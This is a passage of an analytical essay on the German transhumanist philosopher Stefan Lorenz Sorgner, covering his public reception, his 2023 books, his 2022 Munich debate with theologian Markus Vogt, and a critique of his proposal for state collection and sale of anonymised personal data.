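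Sorgner does not seem to have answered the manifesto directly, but he had given FIfF-Kommunikation roughly this reply a year earlier: "Human beings have always been engineered." The charge about information also fits him badly, because it applies to people who expect to leave their bodies behind, and Sorgner ties each person's good to the needs of a particular body. As for the occupied institutions, Hoff, one of the six, has elsewhere described transhumanism as notoriously hard to define as a philosophical position and best understood as a countercultural movement in the liberal tradition. A movement that vague can still be influential, but it is hard to say which institutions it has taken over.

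Opposition continued in June 2026, when Dirk Lüddecke argued that transhumanism is incompatible with liberal democracy. He wrote the essay, *Transhumanismus und liberale Demokratie*, for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats. He thinks transhumanism has no concept of the dignity of the person or of the active, responsible citizen, and he contrasts it with Pericles's Athens, where people thought badly of anyone who took no part in public affairs.

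The point about citizens does apply to Sorgner, since under a politics of negative freedom people have to do little more than leave one another alone. But it is too sweeping a judgement on transhumanists. In the 2016 interview, Hughes insisted that every citizen has an obligation to engage in democracy, and Sorgner called public debate the best protection against political structures that nobody wants.

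### Cicero and Markus Gabriel

According to John Cabot University's *Professor Sorgner Judges at the Austrian Governmental Award Patent 2018* (2018), the Katholikentag, a large gathering of German Catholics, invited Sorgner to discuss transhumanism. The Austrian patent office put him on the jury for a state prize, with the heads of the motorcycle maker KTM and of IBM Austria. In September, IEET (2018) reported an interview in the Viennese paper Die Presse am Sonntag, under the headline prediction that Europe would "turn into a Disneyland". The Austrian daily Der Standard followed about a month later.

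The March 2019 issue of the magazine Cicero, which went on sale a day before the book, carried a conversation between Sorgner and Markus Gabriel, a bestselling philosopher at the University of Bonn. Under the heading "Der Übermensch ist unsere Hoffnung" ("The Übermensch is our hope"), the journalist Alexander Kissler questioned them about the book and other current topics. IEET's *Sorgner's Philosophical Approach* (2019) describes an "enormous tension" between the two philosophies. Gabriel is known for a "new realism" according to which people can know things as they really are, including moral facts, whereas Sorgner is a nihilist about both truth and morality.

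Gabriel has since gone further than Sorgner, who had only been curious about a moral algorithm. In June 2026 Gabriel spoke at phil.cologne, and Bos reported in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger article *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“* ("Kant was an imbecile") that he wants to leave moral questions to AI. In Frank's *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*, published in the same newspaper, he explains why AI can improve our moral judgement and where its limits should lie. Nothing suggests that Gabriel got the idea from Sorgner, and it suits Gabriel's philosophy better, because if there are moral facts, a machine might be better than we are at finding them.

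### The popular books of 2023

In October 2019 Sorgner spoke at a symposium on "better humans" in the Stadthalle, the municipal events hall in Fürth, Bavaria. He called for a new approach to personal digital data, arguing that such data can help people live healthily. Kleine-Gunk and Sorgner (2023) recall in *Homo ex Machina* that most of the audience was predictably outraged. Only seven months earlier, in "Übermensch", he had recommended anonymity and chaos on the internet. These positions are compatible if researchers can use health data without knowing whose it is, but his emphasis had clearly changed. By 2022 he wanted the state to collect data comprehensively.

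Bernd Kleine-Gunk, a doctor and president of the German Society of Anti-Aging Medicine, also attended the symposium. He and Sorgner got talking in the break, which led to "Homo ex Machina", a book of some 450 pages from the large commercial publisher Goldmann. Kleine-Gunk calls himself a sceptical transhumanist and Sorgner a convinced one. They wrote separate chapters, with Kleine-Gunk concentrating on how the technologies work and Sorgner on what to think of them, and they argue in dialogues between the chapters. They disagree about the birth of the first genetically modified babies in China, among other things. Two chapters cover AI, and the longer one calls it the alternative to natural stupidity. Others cover mind uploading and the singularity, the point at which machines are supposed to start improving themselves beyond human control or understanding, which the book nicknames "the transhumanist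 hereafter".

The joint foreword by Kleine-Gunk and Sorgner is much breezier than "Übermensch". They report predictions that people will live for 250 or 500 years, that thousand-year-olds will go surfing, and that memory chips in the brain will end quiz shows because everyone will know everything. Kleine-Gunk and Sorgner attribute the grandest promises to "the adherents" of transhumanism and place uploading in the distant future, but maintain that many of these visions have begun to come true. They cite cochlear implants, which let people with damaged inner ears hear, and digital copies of dead rock stars that sing duets with living colleagues.

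Both examples are overstated. A cochlear implant replaces a lost function, which is far less than a chip that supplies knowledge would do. A digital singer is a performance that other people control, so it isn't evidence about whether a mind could survive in a computer. The foreword does mention the main objections: the fear of a society split into the enhanced and the rest, and the memory of Nazi eugenics.

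The other book of that year, "Transhumanismus", published by Westend, is a debate between Sorgner and Philip von Becker. He has since argued in German for a "metahumanism" between transhumanism and critical posthumanism, in a chapter of Vogt and Frankenreiter's *Mensch werden*. His own journalism is harder to find than interviews with him. Focus magazine enlisted him as an expert commentator for its website, but the clearest recent example of an article by him is Italian. John Cabot University's *Overcoming the Biological Limits of Humanity* (2025) reports that he wrote an essay on transhumanism and identity for a special issue of the newsmagazine L'Espresso.

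### How much influence?

The invitations are the best evidence of his standing. Public broadcasters, a patent office, the organisers of the Katholikentag and, later, the Catholic Academy in Bavaria all invited him to speak. Vogt (2023), a critic, counts him among the most prominent representatives of the transhumanist movement. But editors who want a debate on transhumanism need somebody to defend it, and few German philosophers will. They may also like a provocative speaker. According to Sorgner's own website, *Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, Max Rauner of the radio station SWR2 called him the "Bad Boy of Philosophy".

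The circulation figures are less useful, mainly because they estimate how many people look at an issue, and nobody knows how many of those people read the interview or agreed with it. John Cabot University's *Professor Stefan Sorgner on Overhuman* gives Cicero more than 550,000 readers, and IEET adds that 125,000 of them are "decision makers". John Cabot University's *Professor Stefan Sorgner Recognized Internationally for Work in Transhumanism* puts Der Standard at 350,000 and Die Presse am Sonntag at a third of a million. The Lifeboat Foundation gives Die Zeit a print run of 520,000 and about two million readers. All of these figures come from organisations with which Sorgner is affiliated.

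Sorgner's website also quotes praise for his work. Gianni Vattimo calls it a point of reference that contemporary culture cannot ignore, and Wolfgang Welsch ranks Sorgner among the world's leading experts on transhumanism and posthumanism. Both men examined his doctoral thesis. Julian Savulescu's praise counts for more, because Sorgner has criticised Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence for years. Even so, publishers ask for endorsements to sell books and print only the favourable ones.

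His influence is easier to see among scholars. Tuncel reviewed the 2019 book, Knoll and Blackford argued with him at length, and Herbrechter quotes him while rejecting what he stands for. German doctoral students also work on the subject. Puzio's Munich dissertation *Über-Menschen* (2021) examines the transhumanist picture of the human being. Most of these people already had a professional interest in Nietzsche, posthumanism or the ethics of technology, so their attention shows that Sorgner matters within a specialised debate, but not whether he influences the general public.

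No study seems to have measured whether Sorgner has changed public opinion or policy. Transhumanism has become better known, but Kleine-Gunk and Sorgner attribute this to Silicon Valley, Elon Musk, Dan Brown's novels and Hollywood. It would be difficult to separate Sorgner's effect from these influences, but a researcher could, for instance, survey an audience before and after one of his talks or look for his arguments in parliamentary papers.

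Sorgner's critics may also have helped him. In the 2016 issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, Karen Kastenhofer and Helge Torgersen discuss the effects of assessing technologies that do not exist yet, such as reliable drugs for improving the brain. By taking a speculative vision seriously, experts can make it look more real than it is and so attract money to it, whatever they intend. If this also happens in newspapers, a manifesto that describes transhumanists as secretly controlling laboratories and governments may have helped their reputation more than an interview in Cicero did.

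## The talk at the Catholic Academy in Bavaria and Markus Vogt's reply

On 4 and 5 November 2022, the Catholic Academy in Bavaria held the conference "Mensch werden" ("Becoming Human") in Munich. Markus Vogt, a theologian who holds the chair of Christian social ethics at the city's Ludwig Maximilian University, planned the programme. Most of the speakers defended some form of humanism, but Sorgner was there to represent the other side. According to Vogt's introduction to the papers, Sorgner's discussion partner was Anna-Maria Riedl, who specialises in the subject.

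The academy's journal, zur debatte (2023), published Sorgner's talk and a somewhat longer reply by Vogt, both only in the online part of the issue. Revised versions followed in 2024 in the volume by Vogt and Frankenreiter. Sorgner made small corrections, such as changing humanity's age from 400,000 to 300,000 years, but left his argument almost unchanged.

### Have humans always been cyborgs?

Sorgner defines a cyborg as any steered organism, rather than the usual combination of organism and machine. He bases this definition on the Greek word for a ship's helmsman, the root of "cybernetic". On his account, a genetic mutation made language possible for early humans, but a child still learns to speak only if its parents and culture teach it, which he calls a "parental upgrade". Language in turn makes us rational, so he sees reason as the result of steering and not as an immaterial spark. He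 concludes that humans have always been cyborgs.

He adds that it is hard to tell where a body ends. The human body contains about 39 trillion non-human cells, mostly in the gut, and about 30 trillion human ones. Some people with cochlear implants adjust them by smartphone, and Sorgner thinks taking away the phone could count as violating their bodily integrity. He would even consider treating unwanted touching of someone's avatar in a virtual world the same way.

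In his reply in *zur debatte*, Vogt agrees that the line between natural and artificial is less firm than people suppose, and he finds the smartphone a reasonable example. But he objects that learning to speak does not make anyone a cyborg in the ordinary sense. Sorgner's best answer is that he uses the word in a broader sense because he wants to show that parents have always shaped their children without asking them, and that implants and gene editing continue this practice. But a definition cannot show this. If a child who learns to talk is a cyborg, so is a trained dog, and the word no longer helps us decide whether a brain implant is a good idea.

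Sorgner also blames the older picture, in which an immaterial reason inhabits a material body, for much discrimination. He traces racism to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which the bright sun stands for the good and the dark shadows are far from it. He traces sexism to the habit of assigning reason to men and feeling to women, and speciesism to the belief that only humans have reason. Vogt calls this too sweeping, and he is surely right, since many people who had never heard of Plato have oppressed others. Vogt adds that the Bible's humanism does not split mind from body in this way, and that many transhumanists are dualists themselves because they treat the mind as data that could live on in a machine. This last point does not apply to Sorgner, who told the academy that mind uploading was highly implausible.

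### Totalitarian, capitalist and human-centred?

Sorgner spent much of the talk answering four charges against transhumanism. He attributed the charge of totalitarianism to Habermas, who had written of breeding fantasies and later compared transhumanist thinking to that of sects. Sorgner replied that transhumanism has no rites, saviours, prayers, saints or commandments, and that its leading figures are all liberals of some kind. He then cited the Russian nationalist Alexander Dugin, who calls transhumanism an idea of the devil because it supports pluralism and the LGBTQIA* movement. Sorgner thinks Dugin describes transhumanism better than Habermas does but is wrong to condemn it.

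Vogt dismisses this as conceptual confusion on Dugin's part. An authoritarian's hatred is indeed weak evidence, because authoritarians hate many things. The list of missing rites also does little to answer a newer version of the charge. Latzer (2026), in *Wie die Techno-Religion unsere Welt verzaubert*, describes transhumanism as a "techno-religion" that makes people dependent, because they hand their judgement over to algorithms, often for convenience. A movement can have this effect without any rites. Latzer is mainly concerned with the prophets of Silicon Valley, but Sorgner's data plan would also give algorithms an important public task.

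The second charge, which Sorgner calls "vampire capitalism", is that transhumanists favour a capitalism with no regard for sustainability or later generations. He answers with objections to the usual climate policies. If one country bans coal power, others build the plants and may sell it the electricity. Taxes would leave meat, flights and heated holiday homes to the rich. Moral appeals work too slowly, and a ban on having children would be totalitarian. He considers population growth the main cause of the problem and, as in his replies to critics, expects prosperity to bring birth rates down. He cites birth rates of 1.5 children per woman in Germany and 1.2 in Italy.

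This is the least convincing part of the talk. Italians have few children, but each Italian causes far more emissions than a person in a poor country with a high birth rate. Sorgner notes that people eat more meat as they grow richer, so prosperity can raise emissions as well as lower them. Vogt similarly argues that consumption has tended to grow faster than technology could reduce its impact. Computers were expected to make offices paperless, but offices used more paper instead. Vogt concludes that people's values have to change as well. Neither man says much about capitalism, which was the subject of the charge.

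Sorgner has a better reply to the charge that transhumanists care only about humans. He says most of them want to extend personhood to some other animals, and technology can spare animals in practice. Singapore has approved the sale of cultured meat, and American researchers have used genetically modified yeast to make cheese without cows. He expects demand for such products to rise automatically, without bans, taxes or campaigns. It will if they are as cheap and as good as the originals, but that is a demanding condition. Vogt supports genome editing for food but finds cultured meat expensive and half-hearted, because people could eat good fruit and vegetables instead. He also points out that one can hold any of these views without being a transhumanist.

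### The data plan

The last charge against transhumanism is injustice. Francis Fukuyama had called it the world's most dangerous idea, partly because he thought it would undermine equality. Sorgner responds with an argument about digital data, which he had set out at length in "We Have Always Been Cyborgs".

1. Data are the new oil. They bring money, power and influence, and science, industry and government all need them.
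2. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes it extremely difficult to collect them comprehensively. In the United States the big technology companies collect them, and in China the state does so even more efficiently.
3. Research and innovation will therefore be efficient only in China, and Europe will grow poorer.
4. The European middle class will feel this early. People will blame dissenters, foreigners, refugees and other minorities, until tension ends in civil war.
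5. To avoid this, the state should collect personal data, remove the identities and sell the data to companies. Algorithms should do most of the analysis, because humans are easily corrupted.
6. The state should spend its profit on something nearly everyone wants. Sorgner thinks this is a longer health span, so the money could pay for public health insurance.

In 2023 Sorgner wrote that the state "must" collect the data, and in 2024 that it "should", but the plan is otherwise the same. His "Euro-Transhumanism" (2026) may contain a later revision.

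The plan differs considerably from the anonymity and chaos Sorgner had recommended in "Übermensch". The state would know who everyone is, and anonymity would begin only when it sells the data. Sorgner does not explain the change in the talk, but presumably he has come to see the loss of useful data as a greater danger than surveillance.

Even if the plan worked perfectly, it would not address Fukuyama's fear of a society in which only some people have enhanced themselves. Nearly everyone in Germany already has health insurance. Paying for it with data would change who bears the cost but would not give poor people access to enhancements that insurers do not cover.

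### Would it work?

Germans are debating who should pay for health care. Heitmann (2026), a Green member of the Bundestag, writes in *Mut zur Reform* that the financing model of the statutory insurance no longer suits this century. But income from data could probably cover very little of the cost. Sorgner gives no figures in the talk, so the rough calculation here is this report's own. In 2024 the statutory insurers spent about €327 billion on some 75 million people, or nearly €4,400 each. Facebook is a generous comparison, because it sells advertising aimed at identifiable users, which is worth more than anonymous records. In 2023 it took in about €70 per European user, which would cover less than 2 percent of the insurers' spending. If ten companies each paid the German state that much per person, the total would cover about a sixth.

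The larger gain might come from better and cheaper treatments, as Sorgner could reply. Researchers would need access to the data for that, but the state would have no particular need to sell it.

The promise to remove identities is also hard to keep. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released hospital records of state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the governor's records by matching postcodes, birth dates and sex with the voter roll. A person's genome is even more revealing, as Sorgner had warned computer scientists in 2016. A state can make such matches harder by removing more detail, but the data then become less useful to buyers.

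Leaving the analysis to algorithms does not help much here. It may prevent a bribed employee from browsing the files, but algorithms are also very good at matching records, and people still decide what the algorithms look for. Vogt doesn't discuss the plan and devotes only one short sentence to digital data, but he is more cautious about algorithms in general. He fears that people will lose the ability to direct themselves, like drivers who blindly follow a navigation system. But he accepts that some loss of control may be worthwhile where AI reduces risks by avoiding human error.

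The state's own files worry me-too critics less than they should.

Critics of technology companies tend to forget that a state, unlike Facebook, can arrest them. Under the plan, the government would keep the original, identifiable data, and every later government would inherit it. This is more alarming if Sorgner is right that impoverished Europeans will turn on refugees and other minorities, because no government should have a file on every resident when that happens.

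His forecast is doubtful in any case. Economic decline may well help populist parties, but Japan's economy stagnated for decades without anything close to a civil war. In the 2024 version, Sorgner still claimed that only China could innovate efficiently, more than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in San Francisco. As of late 2026, the strongest public AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese laboratories make the best models that anyone can download, but these are some months behind. So a country can lead in AI without the state collecting everybody's data.

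Sorgner was more accurate about Europe, which has fallen behind both countries. But most of the remedies under discussion differ from his. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *In der Debatte August 2026* (2026), an overview of current debates, lists more competition, more venture capital and a genuine digital single market.

He also exaggerates the effect of the GDPR, which permits research on personal data under certain safeguards and does not apply to truly anonymous data. Some of the obstacles to using data have other causes. Adler, Kelber and Lüder (2026), in *Arbeitsgruppe GeBeDi*, write that good data could improve care, prevention and research, but that the central parts of Germany's digital health system currently achieve none of this. Ulrich Kelber might be expected to be critical, as a former federal commissioner for data protection. Still, the state's struggles with electronic patient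 records are a reason to doubt that it could manage everyone's data on everything else.

The EU has meanwhile chosen a more modest way to make data available. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will let researchers and companies apply to a public authority for access to health data, in most cases from 2029. They will have to work in a secure environment and may not try to identify anyone or use the data for advertising or to set insurance premiums. Patients can opt out of having their data used this way. ICT&health's *Deutschland treibt EU-Gesundheitsdatenraum voran* describes the project as a current focus of German health policy. Like Sorgner's plan, the project is meant to use data for better health, but it covers only health data, and the authorities charge fees to cover costs rather than to make a profit. It also shows that European law can allow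 large-scale research without his plan.

### Health, evolution and Habermas

Vogt objects that Sorgner makes "living longer in good health" the guiding standard of ethics. He argues that health is valuable because it allows people to do other things, so it cannot give life a purpose and nobody should try to maximise it. But Sorgner claims only that nearly everyone wants health, not that it is everyone's highest good. He can also use Vogt's point in his own defence, since a liberal state can support health precisely because it serves so many different purposes. The objection is stronger against the data plan. Vogt mentions Juli Zeh's novel "Corpus Delicti", about a state that has made health its supreme principle and monitors its citizens for that purpose. Sorgner does not want such a state, but his plan would give it most of the information it needed.

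Vogt also accuses Sorgner of appealing to evolution to justify norms, which could lead to a supposed right of the stronger. This seems to be a misreading. Sorgner says that an evolutionary view of the world "suggests" the transhumanists' norms, not that it proves them, and in the same talk he attacks the idea that people should act according to nature, because others have used it against homosexuals. He does make a different mistake when he argues that, because there is no moral merit in "genetic roulette", intervening is the morally appropriate response. This doesn't follow, just as the lack of moral merit in the weather doesn't mean that we ought to control it.

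Vogt is right that the talk does not refute Habermas. Sorgner addresses the remarks about breeding and sects, but not the worry that children might come to see themselves as their parents' products. His best answer to that worry is still his older one, that upbringing also shapes children permanently. Vogt also recalls Habermas's worry that respect for human dignity may gradually wear away if people get used to treating embryos as material. Sorgner could point out that Germany has allowed limited genetic testing of embryos since 2011, with no obvious loss of respect for children. This is only modest evidence, because avoiding a grave disease is very different from designing a child.

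Vogt does not want to ban enhancement outright. He considers the boundary between therapy and enhancement fluid, and he thinks a general ban would be ethically implausible and could not win international agreement. He cites a proposal by the theologian Philipp Reisinger for public bodies that would license enhancements, much as cars and medicines are licensed. He calls the right attitude *Risikomündigkeit*, roughly "maturity about risk", which means accepting some dangers while avoiding catastrophic ones. Sorgner could probably accept such a licensing body if it tested products for safety and let customers decide for themselves what a good life is.

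### Do liberal rights need humanism?

Vogt's most serious objection is that Sorgner cannot justify his attachment to the liberal tradition, though Vogt finds that attachment congenial. He argues that liberalism depends on human rights, which grew out of the humanist view of the person that Sorgner wants to leave behind. Vogt says that most transhumanists may favour liberal democracy, but their liberalism could quickly turn into its opposite without a foundation.

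Sorgner accepts part of this. In *What does it Mean to Harm a Person*, Sorgner (2020) argues that the current legal treatment of human dignity is no longer plausible and that the law cannot simply keep its traditional division between persons and objects. He would have to reply that the reason for keeping rights can differ from their origin. People can value freedom of speech because they have seen what happens without it, whatever its first defenders believed. Vogt and Frankenreiter give this reply some support in their introduction, where they call humanism open as to its justification and admit that people won human rights more against the Church than through it. If Christians and atheists can support the same rights for different reasons, perhaps a sceptic can too.

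However, Christians and atheists who do so still agree that every human being has dignity, whereas Sorgner questions the concept itself. His liberalism then depends on people continuing to like its results. That may be enough in good times, but in a crisis like the one he predicts, it offers less to an unpopular minority, whose members would want to say that they have rights whether or not the majority finds them useful.

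In his June 2026 essay for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Lüddecke goes further than Vogt and treats transhumanism as incompatible with liberal democracy, not merely unable to justify it. The essay's summary and opening don't mention Sorgner, and the foundation promoted it with a photograph of the American futurist Ray Kurzweil. But Lüddecke's complaint that transhumanists have no concept of personal dignity fits Sorgner unusually well, because Sorgner has argued against the prevailing concept for years. Lacking a philosophical foundation for democracy is not the same as opposing it, however, since many loyal citizens have no such foundation either.

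The data plan also gives some support to Lüddecke's point about active citizens. Under the plan, people serve the common good mainly by producing data, which they do anyway. Sorgner could rightly answer that the plan doesn't stop them from voting or joining a party, but he gives them no particular reason to do so.
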